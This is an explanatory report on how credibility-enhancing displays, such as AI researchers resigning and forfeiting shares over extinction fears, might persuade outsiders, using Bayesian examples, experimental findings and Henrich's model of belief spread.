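# Credibility-enhancing displays and AI researchers who act on their stated risk beliefs

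## What a credibility-enhancing display is

A credibility-enhancing display, or CRED, is an act that a person would be unlikely to perform if they did not hold the belief they profess. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed the idea in 2009 as part of a theory of how people decide which beliefs to adopt from others. Researchers have used it mostly to explain religious commitment, and more recently to explain why some advocates of solar panels persuade more of their neighbours than others do. It is also relevant to a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some people who build or used to build advanced AI systems say that the technology could kill or permanently disempower humanity, which this report calls the catastrophe claim. Some of them have left jobs, changed careers or given away money because of it. If Henrich is right, these acts should persuade other people more than the warnings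 alone.

### The outsider's problem

An outsider, meaning someone who neither works in AI nor belongs to a community concerned with AI risk, has almost no way to check the catastrophe claim, mainly because it concerns systems that do not exist yet. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). He puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, Fortune (2026) reported. But he thinks the risk from present models is low, according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. He worries about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, which he thinks could arise once AI systems start improving themselves. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, made the same distinction in a CNN interview.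 International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quoted him as saying that current models carry no risk of extinction. So an outsider who uses a current chatbot and finds it harmless has not tested the claim.

Insiders are somewhat better placed because they work with systems before release and know what their colleagues say in private. But they cannot show anyone the future system, and the arguments linking present systems to catastrophe are long, technical, and disputed among specialists. Most people who hear the claim will probably judge the people who make it instead.

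What those people say is weak evidence of what they believe, because they could have other reasons for saying it. Warning that AI might kill everyone makes the technology sound powerful, which may impress investors, and brings attention to whoever gives the warning. Coxon evidently expected this suspicion. His resignation post included the sentence "This is not a marketing stunt", which Mills (2026) quoted in *Scoop*, her report for Axios, but someone carrying out a marketing stunt would write that too. Coxon also claimed, in a passage reproduced by NDTV, that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears in the press to sound sensible. If he is right, public statements may understate private belief as easily as they overstate it.

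Some people are only partly outsiders. The reviewer in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* had not thought much about AI risk before reading the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues for the catastrophe claim. The reviewer did not identify with the community around LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, but knew the forum well enough to post there. Such people are much easier to hear from than people who have never come across the forum, but their reactions are an unreliable guide to everyone else's.

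### The blue mushrooms

Henrich started from the problem that language, which lets people pass on useful knowledge quickly, also lets them pass on beliefs they do not hold. A learner who took every statement at face value would be easy to exploit. Henrich proposed that natural selection gave people a partial defence: before they adopt a belief, they look for acts that the person professing it would not perform if that person believed something else.

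In his example, a speaker tells an observer that the blue mushrooms in the forest are safe to eat, and the observer has to decide whether to believe it. (Papers on the theory usually call the speaker a "model", meaning someone whom others copy.) The speaker may be honest, or may have a motive to mislead, for instance if the observer is a rival and the speaker would benefit from their illness. An honest speaker and a dishonest one would use the same words, so the words do little to help the observer tell them apart.

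Then the speaker picks a blue mushroom and eats it. This is easy for a speaker who believes the mushrooms are safe, but one who believes they are poisonous would be taking a serious risk of death, and very few people would do that to make a lie more convincing. The observer can now be fairly confident that the speaker believes the mushrooms are safe.

The observer, who has not examined the mushroom, has formed a second-order belief, which is a belief about what the speaker believes. *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*, by Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, defines the term as "what I believe about what you believe" and treats the effect of actions on such beliefs as the essence of the theory. *How 'credibility-enhancing displays' can boost sales and drive people to action*, Walsh's summary of their research for the MIT Sloan School of Management,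 states the same inference in reverse, that someone who did not truly believe in a thing would not make the sacrifice of acting on it.

In an earlier working paper, *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion*, Henrich (2007) called these acts "inferentially potent displays", meaning that an observer can infer a lot from them. He set out to explain extreme cases such as ritual mutilation, animal sacrifice and martyrdom, as well as more mundane actions that influence what people learn from one another.

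The mushroom example fits AI researchers imperfectly, partly because eating the mushroom also tests whether it is safe. By the next morning, an observer can see whether the speaker has fallen ill, which is evidence about the mushroom as well as the speaker's belief. A researcher's resignation from an AI company doesn't test whether AI is dangerous.

The example also concerns a promise of safety, whereas the catastrophe claim is a warning. Someone who warns that the blue mushrooms are poisonous would back up the warning by not eating them. That is usually a weak display, because people avoid mushrooms for many reasons, including taste. It becomes a strong one if the speaker is hungry and the mushrooms are the only food for miles. To learn from what a speaker turns down, an observer therefore has to know how attractive it was. For AI researchers, it is usually a well-paid job, often with company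 shares.

### Whose cost counts

Kraft-Todd and colleagues describe credibility-enhancing displays as acts that people who hold a belief expect to benefit from, and that people who do not hold it expect to lose from. The loss that matters to the observer is the one someone without the belief would expect. A display need not be a sacrifice, because a true believer may lose little or nothing, or even gain. Someone who eats a mushroom they believe is safe, for example, gives up nothing in their own view.

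Company shares are an example. Shares promised to an employee become the employee's own when they vest. Coxon told Mills that this takes six months at Anthropic, and he left after four. Suppose two employees are each two months short of vesting. One expects AI to make the company enormously valuable and sees no great danger in it, so to her, leaving now means giving up a large sum for no reason. The other thinks there is a good chance that AI kills everyone within a few years. He may value the shares much less, since he doubts he will have long to spend the money, and he may badly want to stop contributing to what he fears, so leaving could be a relief.

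On Henrich's account, the colleague's resignation is evidence that he believes what he says, even if he gave up nothing he expected to enjoy. He places a low value on his shares because of that belief, and someone who lacked it would have stayed for the money.

An act can also be expensive and still be weak evidence of belief. People quit well-paid jobs because they are exhausted, have quarrelled with a manager, or have a better offer from a rival. If someone with no fear of AI would have left in the same circumstances, the departure is poor evidence of fear, however much money was at stake. Leaving after shares vest is weaker evidence than leaving before, because a non-believer would give up much less money by doing it. Mills points out that other AI researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, and presumably after their stock had vested.

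The strength of a display depends on what the observer knows. A colleague of the departing researcher can probably estimate the value of the forfeited shares to within a factor of about two. An outsider may not know what vesting is, or may assume that anyone with such a résumé will soon be rich again. The same resignation is then a strong display to the colleague and a weak one to the outsider. This makes it difficult to persuade outsiders through personal sacrifices, because the people best able to appreciate what was given up mostly already have a view on AI risk.

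### What researchers have done

People who hold the catastrophe claim have acted on it in three main ways. Some have resigned from AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, and Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later. An article in Fortune (2026) on why Coxon's post spread so widely counts these departures among the earlier warnings.

Others have changed careers. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky first tried to build artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's. He turned to safety research and public warnings when he came to think such a system could be deadly.

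Others again have given money, for example by donating part of a salary or shareholding to organisations that try to reduce the risk.

Some of these acts are easier for outsiders to notice than others. A resignation happens on a particular day, and the person can announce it. A change of career takes years, and an outsider who meets someone in their present job may never learn what they used to do. A donation can stay private unless the donor mentions it, and donors who do may be suspected of giving to be admired.

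### From sincerity to action

Even when an outsider notices the act, three things have to happen before it affects what the outsider does. The act has to show that the speaker is sincere, that sincerity has to make the claim more believable, and the outsider has to act on it. These steps are easy to confuse, and separating them clarifies most of the disagreement over whether resignations "work".

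The definition of a CRED concerns sincerity, which is less simple than the mushroom example suggests. Eating a mushroom points to one belief, that the mushroom is safe, but resigning from an AI company is compatible with several. The researcher may think that AI could kill everyone, or may regard extinction as far-fetched and leave because they think their employer is careless in ordinary ways or object to some of its customers. What the researcher says on leaving helps to settle which belief it was, but the observer is then partly relying on words again.

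A sincere speaker can still be wrong. The mushroom eater may believe the mushroom is safe and die from eating it. Martyrs, who are among the cases Henrich wanted to explain, have died for religions that contradict one another, so at least some of them died for sincere but false beliefs. How far an observer should move towards a sincere speaker's view depends on whether the speaker is in a position to know. AI researchers clearly know more than outsiders about building and training current systems, but it is far less clear that this makes them much better at predicting what a superintelligence would do.

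The distinction is easy to miss in Coxon's case because the most famous sentence of his post is about belief. He wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic and was writing in a personal capacity, replied in a thread quoted by Fortune that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. An outsider can accept both statements and still have formed only a second-order belief, that AI researchers are frightened, without deciding whether their fear is justified.

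In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, a commentary for Fortune, Forlini (2026) gives a different answer to each of the three questions. She covers AI professionally, so she isn't a typical outsider, but she was writing with the general public in mind. She was satisfied that Coxon was sincere, because he had given up his shares and so was "putting his money where his mouth is." She wanted much more support for the claim itself, complaining that the post contained no proof and no specific cases in which the companies had ignored warning signs. A friend who reports on arts and culture had asked her what to do about the coming apocalypse, but Forlini could find no answer in the post, whose main appeal was to other AI researchers. She thought that without more detail Coxon was more likely to create anxiety than change.

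Her complaint about action points to another way the AI case differs from the standard ones. The mushroom eater wants the observer to eat mushrooms. The advocates whom Kraft-Todd and colleagues studied wanted their neighbours to install solar panels, and some had installed panels themselves. In both cases the observer can copy what the speaker did. An outsider has no job at an AI company to resign from, and so has to find some other response. Forlini noted that people on social media were already suggesting calls to legislators. Someone who makes that call, rather than imitating Coxon, must have come to believe, at least to some degree, that the danger is real, and must also think the call might do some good.

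## How an observer reads a costly act

Forlini accepted that Coxon meant what he wrote but still wanted more support for it. An observer with fairly ordinary starting assumptions should end up close to her position, even though it can look grudging when Coxon had just given up his shares. A small calculation shows why, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

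### From the act to sincerity

Suppose an observer gives the catastrophe claim a 5% chance of being true. The observer also roughly estimates that any one researcher at an AI company would believe the claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. The second figure is still fairly high because people in a small field can talk one another into mistakes.

From these figures the observer can work out how likely a particular researcher is to believe the claim:

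0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.315

That is 31.5%. The calculation ignores everything the researcher has said because it assumes that someone who doesn't believe the claim has as much reason to voice it as someone who does. That assumption is too cynical for most real cases, but an act should help most when it holds.

Now the researcher resigns and forfeits a large block of shares. The observer thinks a believer would do this with probability 0.10 and a non-believer with probability 0.01. The probability that the researcher is sincere, meaning that they believe the claim they profess, becomes:

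(0.315 × 0.10) ÷ (0.315 × 0.10 + 0.685 × 0.01) = 0.0315 ÷ 0.03835 = 0.82

So one resignation has taken the observer from thinking the researcher probably doesn't believe the claim to being fairly confident that they do.

The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio between the probability that a believer would leave and the probability that a non-believer would. The fact that 90% of believers in this example keep their jobs therefore does not weaken the evidence about the one who left. An act that one believer in a thousand would perform is just as informative if only one non-believer in ten thousand would perform it.

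### From sincerity to truth

The observer cares about the researcher's state of mind mainly as a clue to whether AI is dangerous. If the claim is true, the chance that a given researcher resigns in this way is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.064. If it is false, the chance is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.037. The resignation is therefore 1.73 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. This likelihood ratio raises a starting probability of 5% to 8.3%.

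That is a modest change for such a costly act, and greater cost would not help much. Imagine a perfect lie detector that proved the researcher sincere. The observer would then know that a researcher believes the claim, which is twice as likely if it is true (0.6) as if it is false (0.3). The likelihood ratio would be 2, and the claim would rise to 9.5%. No sacrifice could take it further. Here is the same example with weaker and stronger acts:

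| How many times likelier a believer is to perform the act | Probability that the speaker is sincere | Probability that the claim is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (the act is uninformative) | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 48% | 6.1% |
| 10 (the resignation above) | 82% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 98% | 9.4% |
| Sincerity proved | 100% | 9.5% |

The general formula makes the reason for the ceiling clear. Let *t* be the probability that an expert of this kind believes the claim if it is true, *f* the probability that they believe it if it is false, and *k* the number of times likelier a believer is than a non-believer to perform the act. Then

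likelihood ratio for the claim = (*tk* + 1 − *t*) ÷ (*fk* + 1 − *f*)

As *k* grows, this approaches *t* ÷ *f* but never exceeds it. The ratio *t* ÷ *f* measures the speaker's competence on this question, meaning how much more likely such people are to believe the claim when it is true than when it is false. A researcher who gives up ten million dollars instead of ten thousand may greatly increase *k* but does not change *t* or *f*.

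An observer with more trust in the researchers' judgment might put the chance that they would believe the claim if it were false at 0.06 instead of 0.3. The same resignation would then raise this observer's probability that the claim is true from 5% to 18%, and proof of sincerity would raise it to 34%. If researchers were equally likely to believe the claim whether or not it were true, even martyrdom should leave the observer's probability at 5%.

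People seem to combine trust and expertise in roughly this way. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) ran five experiments in which participants judged the value of hypothetical used cars. Participants saw the blue book value (a standard guide price), estimates from people who had examined the car, or both. The examiners varied in how much they knew about cars, and some were friends of the buyer or the seller. An examiner's bias had a larger effect on participants' judgments when the examiner was more expert. This suggests that suspicion of hype matters most for the AI researchers whose opinions would otherwise carry the most weight, and that they also gain the most from removing it.

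It is hard for an outsider to estimate how well a researcher can judge the catastrophe claim, because skill at building current systems is no guarantee of skill at predicting superintelligence. It also matters whether the researcher's fear came before or after the work. Someone who feared AI as a student and joined a safety team because of it would probably believe the claim whether or not their later work supported it, so their belief reflects little of what they learned on the job. The belief of someone who joined to build products and became afraid because of the work is more informative. A careful observer should therefore give more weight to the second person's resignation, even if both forfeit the same number of shares.

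A display changes an observer's beliefs less if they already trust the speaker. Suppose the researcher's words alone had made the observer 90% sure that the researcher was sincere. The observer would already give the claim a probability of 8.9%, and the resignation would raise it only to about 9.5%. Displays should therefore have the most effect on people who suspect a marketing stunt but respect the speaker's expertise. Someone who says "I never doubted that they believe it" is unlikely to change their mind because another researcher quits.

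Several resignations should count for more than one, but how much more depends on whether the researchers formed their views independently. If they did, each resignation multiplies the odds by 1.73, and ten would raise the observer's probability for the claim from 5% to 93%. I doubt any sensible observer would update that much, and they shouldn't, because researchers at the same few companies read the same papers and talk to one another. If one is wrong, the others may well be wrong for the same reason. In the extreme case where they all share a single opinion, ten resignations would put their sincerity beyond doubt but raise the probability of the claim only to 9.5%.

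Anyone who treats the researchers as independent also has to count those who stay. With these numbers, each colleague who could have resigned and didn't is very slight evidence against the claim, and about nineteen of them cancel out one resignation. Outsiders probably get a lopsided sample, because only resignations make the news.

### What makes a display strong

The example also shows that a display is strong when an observer thinks believers are much more likely than non-believers to perform it.

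The most obvious condition is that non-believers would lose a lot by performing the act, which makes them unlikely to do it. If forfeiting the shares would have meant little to someone with no fear of AI, perhaps because they were already rich, the 0.01 probability in the example should be higher. Believers may not feel the loss, which fits the phrase "seemingly costly displays" in Henrich's working paper.

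Other motives for leaving also raise the chance that a non-believer resigns. Suppose that in a bad year an extra 5% of staff leave from exhaustion, whatever they think about AI. Believers now leave with probability 0.15 and non-believers with probability 0.06. A believer is only 2.5 times as likely to leave as a non-believer, so a resignation raises the observer's probability for the claim to 6.5% instead of 8.3%. The believers are as frightened as before and give up just as much, but the observer finds it harder to distinguish them from people who are tired.

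Compulsion has the same effect, but more strongly. A researcher who loses their job in layoffs has shown nothing about their beliefs, however much money they lose. If the company fired them for refusing to stop issuing warnings, the refusal is the display, and the observer should ask how many non-believers would also have refused. Social pressure is a milder case. When everyone in a group of friends gives to AI safety organisations and thinks less of those who don't, some people will give to keep their friends.

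The act also has to fit one specific claim. Suppose that one in five of the researchers who reject the catastrophe claim think their employer is careless in ordinary ways and would resign as readily as believers. A non-believer's chance of resigning then rises from 0.01 to 0.028, and the probability that the person who resigned believes the claim falls from 82% to 62%. Stopping pension contributions would fit a prediction of extinction within ten years much more closely than resigning does, although a shortage of cash could also explain it.

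Few people would hear about the pension, however, and an act can persuade only observers who notice it and understand roughly what a non-believer would lose by doing it. Meeting this condition can make it harder to meet the one about motives. A researcher who announces a resignation to millions of people shows them what they gave up, but also gains attention, which a non-believer might want. A resignation that a journalist uncovers a year later is more convincing evidence of belief, but most unannounced resignations never become widely known.

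### The early experiments

In his 2009 paper, Henrich drew on experiments by psychologists who were mostly studying imitation or persuasion. The experiments are useful partly because nobody designed them to support his theory, but they fit it less exactly than purpose-built tests would.

Harper and Sanders (1975) ran the study closest to the blue mushroom example. Adults offered young children unfamiliar foods, and some of the adults also ate the food themselves. The children ate more of it after seeing an adult eat it. They were also more willing to follow their mother than a stranger.

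This could mean that the children took the adult's eating as a sign that the food was good, or that children eat more when they have company. Addessi, Galloway and colleagues (2005), in *Specific social influences on the acceptance of novel foods in 2–5-year-old children*, pointed out that no experiment had separated these explanations by testing whether it mattered that the adult ate the same food as the child. They gave 27 children at a day-care centre an unfamiliar food while an adult sat with them and ate nothing, ate food of a different colour, or ate food of the same colour. The children accepted and ate more when the colours matched than in the other two cases. Company alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, and the result is consistent with the condition that a display should fit a specific claim.

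The effect is not dependable, though. In a 1999 comparison of five ways teachers might get children to try new foods, teachers who ate the food themselves did no better than teachers who simply served it. Offering a choice or promising dessert worked better. Hendy and Raudenbush (2000) found that teachers who ate in silence had little influence, whereas teachers who ate with obvious enthusiasm had some, at least until a classmate set a different example. This is broadly what Henrich would expect, because an act should work best when it accompanies a professed belief, and a teacher who eats in silence may just be doing their job.

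Other experiments compared the effects of preaching and practice. Rosenhan and White (1967) had children play a miniature bowling game with an adult. Players won gift certificates, which they could put in a collection box for orphans beside the game. About half of the children who watched the adult donate some of the winnings gave some of their own when they played alone. Children who had not seen an adult donate gave little or nothing.

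Bryan and Walbek (1970) used a similar game to test the effects of an adult's words and actions separately. The adult either gave or kept the winnings, and spoke in favour of generosity or greed, or about something neutral. The adult's actions affected how much the children gave, but the adult's words made no reliable difference.

Rushton (1975) found much the same with 140 children. Those who saw a generous adult gave more than those who saw a selfish one, even when the adult preached the opposite. When Rushton retested the children two months later, the most generous were those who had watched an adult give without comment.

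These results are good evidence that actions influence children more than preaching does. They are weaker evidence for credibility-enhancing displays, because the silent giver influenced children at least as much as the one who preached, so the effect did not depend on a stated belief. The children may have copied what they took to be normal behaviour in an unfamiliar room with a collection box. An outsider who hears about a researcher's resignation has no similar behaviour to copy, so the resignation can persuade them only through what they infer about the researcher's beliefs. The bowling games did not measure such inferences.

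In an experiment on adult persuasion, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) gave people an interview about whether the courts should have more power or less. The speaker was a prosecutor for some readers and a convicted criminal for others. When the criminal argued for weaker courts, which would have benefited him, readers' opinions moved slightly the other way. When he argued for stronger courts, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor.

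The criminal gave up only the chance to argue for what would have suited him. So words alone can work somewhat like a display when the speaker would be unlikely to say them for selfish reasons. An AI researcher's warning that their own industry is dangerous may work this way too, depending on what the observer takes the researcher's interest to be. Anyone who thinks that talk of extinction helps to sell AI will hear the warning as self-serving, as if the criminal had argued for lenient courts. Leaving the company and giving up its shares would do more to ease that suspicion than further warnings.

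Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) distinguished two biases that a listener may suspect in a speaker. In reporting bias, the speaker knows the truth but has reasons not to tell it, for instance because the audience wants to hear something else. In knowledge bias, the speaker is honest but wrong, because their background has given them a distorted picture. In the experiment, a speech in favour of protecting the environment persuaded readers more when the speaker's background or audience had led them to expect the opposite view.

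This distinction closely matches the two steps of the worked example. Giving up shares is a good answer to a charge of reporting bias, since it suggests the researcher isn't saying these things for money, but it does little to answer a charge of knowledge bias. An observer who thinks AI researchers spend too much time with people who share their fears will still think so after one resigns, and may take the resignation as a sign of how far the fear has gone.

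These points also may not apply to the catastrophe claim. A habit of trusting people who act on their beliefs makes most sense where a false belief soon does harm, as with poisonous food or seed that won't grow. It is less clear that people would apply it to claims nobody can check. But a habit that worked for food could easily extend to other subjects if it did little harm there. Henrich, who is interested in religion, assumes that it does extend, and the food experiments can't show whether he is right.

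### Credibility-enhancing displays and costly signals

Economists and biologists had an explanation for costly acts long before Henrich's. A costly signal is an act that reveals a hidden quality or commitment because those who lack it would lose too much by doing it. Spence (1973) applied the idea to job applicants. Anyone can promise to work hard, but a demanding degree is easier for diligent people to complete, so an employer can treat it as evidence of diligence even if the course taught nothing useful. Zahavi (1975) made a similar argument about animals, and the peacock's tail has become the usual example.

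The two theories can describe the same act, such as a churchgoer putting a large sum in the collection plate. In a signalling account, the gift shows that the giver is committed to the congregation. Other members then trust the giver more and help them when they need it. People who planned to leave next month would not gain enough from this to justify the expense, so the gift separates reliable members from the rest. In Henrich's account, the gift shows that the giver really expects God to reward generosity. Others become more inclined to believe that God does, and once they believe it, giving seems worthwhile to them too.

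A signal gives the observer information about the sender, which the observer uses to decide how to treat the sender, whereas a credibility-enhancing display changes what the observer believes about the world. Signalling does not require anyone to have beliefs. A peahen, for example, presumably has no opinion about how healthy a peacock is.

Signalling persists because the sender gets better treatment and the receiver picks better partners. Henrich's theory doesn't require either side to benefit. People may copy a costly practice along with the belief that justifies it and all end up worse off, a possibility he formalizes in a model of whole populations.

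Henrich thought signalling explained religious sacrifice poorly. He argued that if signalling requires the act to be more expensive for non-believers, it has trouble explaining the sacrifice of a sheep, because believers and non-believers each lose one sheep. This objection isn't decisive, because signalling also works when people make the same sacrifice but benefit from it unequally. An entry fee can separate people who want to belong to a group for life from people who want to exploit it for a month, even though both pay the same amount. A gang tattoo does almost no harm to a loyal member but could get a defector killed. Similarly, unvested shares have the same market price for everyone but are worth less to an employee who expects a catastrophe.

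For AI researchers, the theories differ mostly in which audience they apply to. An AI safety organisation that is considering hiring someone who has just resigned probably accepts the catastrophe claim already, and wants to know whether this person will stay committed when the work is badly paid and discouraging. The forfeited shares are useful evidence of that, and signalling theory describes the situation well. An outsider is not going to hire the researcher or work with them, so the resignation has to change the outsider's view of AI to matter to them, and only Henrich's theory is about that kind of change.

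Approval from people inside the field can also make the display less convincing to those outside it. If resigning brings admiration, job offers and invitations to speak, people may resign to get them. An outsider who knows about these rewards should raise their estimate of how often a non-believer would resign. In the worst case, everyone who leaves an AI company says they left over safety, whatever their actual reason, because it sounds better than the alternatives. Signalling theorists call it pooling when people with and without the hidden quality send the same signal, which then stops being informative.

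The theories also differ in some of their predictions. Signalling theory predicts that people who perform the costly act really are better partners. Ruffle and Sosis (2007) found this pattern in Israel, where men who attended synagogue more often behaved more cooperatively in an economic game. Henrich's theory doesn't predict this unless the belief encourages cooperation. It does predict that observers adopt the speaker's belief, and that they do so because they have become more confident that the speaker holds it. Signalling theory predicts neither, and the solar-panel experiments tested the role of confidence. Henrich's theory would also gain support if some costly habits, perhaps in diet or sleep, spread without affecting anyone's standing with others.

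Both predictions could be true, since a resignation could both impress a future employer and persuade a stranger. To tell the effects apart, a researcher would need to ask observers separately whether they trust the person who resigned, whether they think that person believes the catastrophe claim, and whether they believe it themselves. It would also help to ask what they think an unworried employee would have lost by resigning. Researchers have rarely collected such data. Singh and Henrich (2020) came closer than most in a study of religious leaders in Indonesia, but they asked how much people typically seemed to lose by performing various acts, without comparing believers with non-believers.

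## How beliefs and costly acts spread together

An outsider who comes to believe a claim may start acting on it, and people who see those acts may come to believe it too. Henrich built a mathematical model of this process to find out when a belief and a costly act can sustain each other in a population.

### Henrich's equations

One of his examples is tofu. Some people believe that eating high-protein vegetable food will make them healthier and more attractive in the long run, and some people eat a lot of expensive tofu. Someone who holds the belief finds tofu more appealing than someone who notices only its price and bland taste. An observer who sees a speaker eating tofu is also more willing to accept what the speaker says about its benefits.

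Everyone in the model either holds the belief or doesn't, and either performs the act or doesn't. At each step, an observer meets one speaker at random. If they differ, the observer may adopt the speaker's belief or behaviour, and is more likely to do so if the speaker seems successful. The observer is also more likely to adopt the speaker's belief if the speaker's behaviour fits what they say.

| Symbol | Meaning |
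| --- | --- |
| φ | Share of the population that holds the belief |
| q | Share of the population that performs the costly act |
| c | Cost of the act, which makes a person look less successful (between 0 and 1) |
| b | Extra appeal of the act to someone who holds the belief |
| σ | How far observers discount whatever a speaker merely says |
| ψ | Credibility regained by a speaker who professes the belief and performs the act |
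| δ | Credibility regained by a speaker who rejects the belief and doesn't perform the act |
| β | How strongly a single meeting influences an observer |

The changes in the two shares over one step are

Δq = βq(1 − q)[bφ − c]

Δφ = ½βφ(1 − φ)[ψq − δ(1 − q) − cψq]

The terms in square brackets determine whether each share rises or falls, and everything outside them affects only how fast it changes. For example, q(1 − q) is zero when everyone or nobody performs the act, because then people never meet anyone who behaves differently.

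The first bracket compares the appeal of the act with its cost. Everyone sees the cost *c*, but only believers, a share φ of the population, see the extra appeal *b*. In the second bracket, ψq is the credibility that the belief gains from people who act on it, and δ(1 − q) is the credibility that disbelief gains from people who do nothing. The last term, cψq, reduces the effect of the displays because the people who perform them look less successful, and observers prefer to copy successful people.

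General scepticism, σ, doesn't appear in either equation. Observers discount the words of believers and non-believers equally, so the two discounts cancel.

### Two thresholds

The act spreads when bφ is greater than *c*, which means that the share of believers must satisfy

φ > c/b

The belief spreads when ψq(1 − c) is greater than δ(1 − q). Collecting the terms in *q* gives q[ψ(1 − c) + δ] > δ, and dividing through gives

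q > 1/[(ψ/δ)(1 − c) + 1]

So the belief and the act each spread only when the other is common enough. With the values in Henrich's 2009 paper (b = 0.4, c = 0.2, ψ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.2), the act spreads if more than 0.2/0.4 = 50% of people hold the belief, and the belief spreads if more than 1/(2 × 0.8 + 1) = 38.5% perform the act.

Suppose that 30% of people hold the belief and 20% perform the act, so both shares are below their thresholds. One step changes them by

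Δq = 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.12 − 0.2) = −0.0026

Δφ = ½ × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.02 − 0.04 − 0.004) = −0.0005

Both shares fall slightly, and they go on falling until the belief and the act disappear. If 70% hold the belief and 60% perform the act, the same step gives

Δq = 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.28 − 0.2) = +0.0038

Δφ = ½ × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.06 − 0.02 − 0.012) = +0.0006

Everyone in this population ends up believing and acting. When only one share is above its threshold, the outcome depends on the exact starting point and on which share changes faster.

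If *b* is no greater than *c*, the act declines even when everyone holds the belief, and the only stable outcome is that nobody believes or acts. If *b* is greater than *c* and δ is zero, so that inaction gives disbelief no extra credibility, the second threshold falls to zero and even very rare displays help the belief to spread. Henrich thought the latter case would occur only in very specialised conditions.

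### A belief that few people act on

Many people can agree with a claim while few act on it. Suppose, with Henrich's values again, that 60% of people hold the belief but only 2% perform the act. There are enough believers for the act to spread, but it does so very slowly because so few people are doing it. Meanwhile the belief declines, because observers keep meeting people whose inaction makes disbelief look reasonable. After nearly 90 steps, the share of believers has dropped to 50% and the share performing the act has risen only to about 3%, and from then on both decline.

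This result depends heavily on δ, which nobody seems to have measured for any belief about AI. The experiments on children's donations bear on it indirectly. According to Henrich, researchers expected that children who saw a hypocritical adult praise giving and then keep everything might be less generous than children who saw no adult, but they didn't find this. The model likewise applies only the general discount σ to a believer who does nothing, with no further penalty. But δ concerns people who reject the belief and live accordingly, as most outsiders' friends and relatives seem to do.

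A few isolated displays therefore die out in a large population, but they can survive if believers are clustered. Suppose 100 people in a city of a million mostly meet one another, and 60 of them hold the belief and 50 perform the act. Both shares are above their thresholds within the group and will grow there, although believers make up less than 0.01% of the city. In the same way, communities concerned with AI risk could sustain costly acts such as giving or changing careers while having almost no effect on anyone else.

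A shock could also push the whole population over both thresholds, but only if it changed what people do as well as what they believe. A frightening news story that raised belief to 60% but left action at 2% would produce the slow decline described above.

In the equations, believers and non-believers are equally likely to perform the act at any given moment, which is an odd simplification. If only believers perform it, only they look less successful because of it. Under Henrich's rules, an observer would then give a believer who acts a weight of (1 − c)(1 − σ + ψ), and one who only talks a weight of 1 − σ. With his values, the first is larger only when σ is above 0.6. The act would then help to persuade people who strongly distrust words alone, but would put others off by making the speaker look less successful. This probably overstates the penalty for AI researchers, because someone who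 leaves a coveted job may look more impressive for it.

### What an outsider could copy

Outsiders can't copy a resignation, so they would need to take up some other act for the belief to spread as it does in the model.

Writing to a legislator is an obvious candidate because it takes little effort and anyone can do it. But a non-believer would lose little by writing a letter, so the letter adds little to a speaker's credibility. An easier act can spread when fewer people hold the belief, but more people have to perform it before the belief spreads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that c = 0.02, b = 0.1, and ψ and δ are both 0.05. Letter-writing then spreads once 20% of people hold the belief, but the belief spreads only once about 51% of people are writing letters and others can see them do it. In Henrich's example, the corresponding figures were 50% and 38.5%.

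Voting is less promising as a credibility-enhancing display. Ballots are secret, and people choose candidates for many reasons, so a vote is almost no evidence of a person's view of AI. Campaigning for a candidate who has promised to regulate AI would be easier to see and harder to attribute to other motives.

Giving money can be as costly as the giver likes, and the bowling-game experiments showed that children copy it. The main difficulty is that *b* may be too small to exceed *c*. Henrich points out that *b* can easily exceed *c* when believers expect the act to earn them an eternal, blissful afterlife. But someone who gives to an organisation working on AI risk gets no more protection from a catastrophe than a neighbour who gives nothing, and one ordinary donation barely changes the odds. Even someone certain of the danger may therefore find that giving isn't worth the cost to them, though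 a sense of duty or the admiration of friends could make up the difference.

Henrich also describes, without working out the equations, a version of the model that fits resignations better. In this version, people decide whether to perform the act when rare circumstances force them to choose, rather than copying it from others. Most people who believe in salvation never seek martyrdom, but some choose death when a ruler orders them to renounce their god, and their deaths can persuade onlookers who will never face the same choice. Citing Stark (1997), Henrich suggests that persecution may help a faith to spread by giving its followers opportunities to make this choice.

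On this view, outsiders reveal nothing about their beliefs by not resigning from an AI company, because they have no job there to leave. Observers would look only at people who could resign, including the staff who stay. But without copying, the belief would also spread more slowly. A resignation may convince one outsider, but that person can then use only words to convince others.

A researcher who resigns can help outsiders act on the same belief by telling them what to do. Henrich cites experiments by Grusec and colleagues (1978) in which children who had both seen an adult give and heard the adult urge generosity applied the lesson in a wider range of situations. Similarly, a researcher who resigns can ask people to support a particular law. Forlini thought Coxon's post lacked this kind of guidance.

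### Frightening claims and chance meetings

To keep the model simple, Henrich assumes in his equations that the belief has no appeal or repugnance of its own, so only success and displays affect how it spreads. That assumption clearly doesn't hold for the catastrophe claim. Elsewhere in the paper, he argues that people pay more attention to ideas that provoke emotion, suggest something to do, and fit what they already think.

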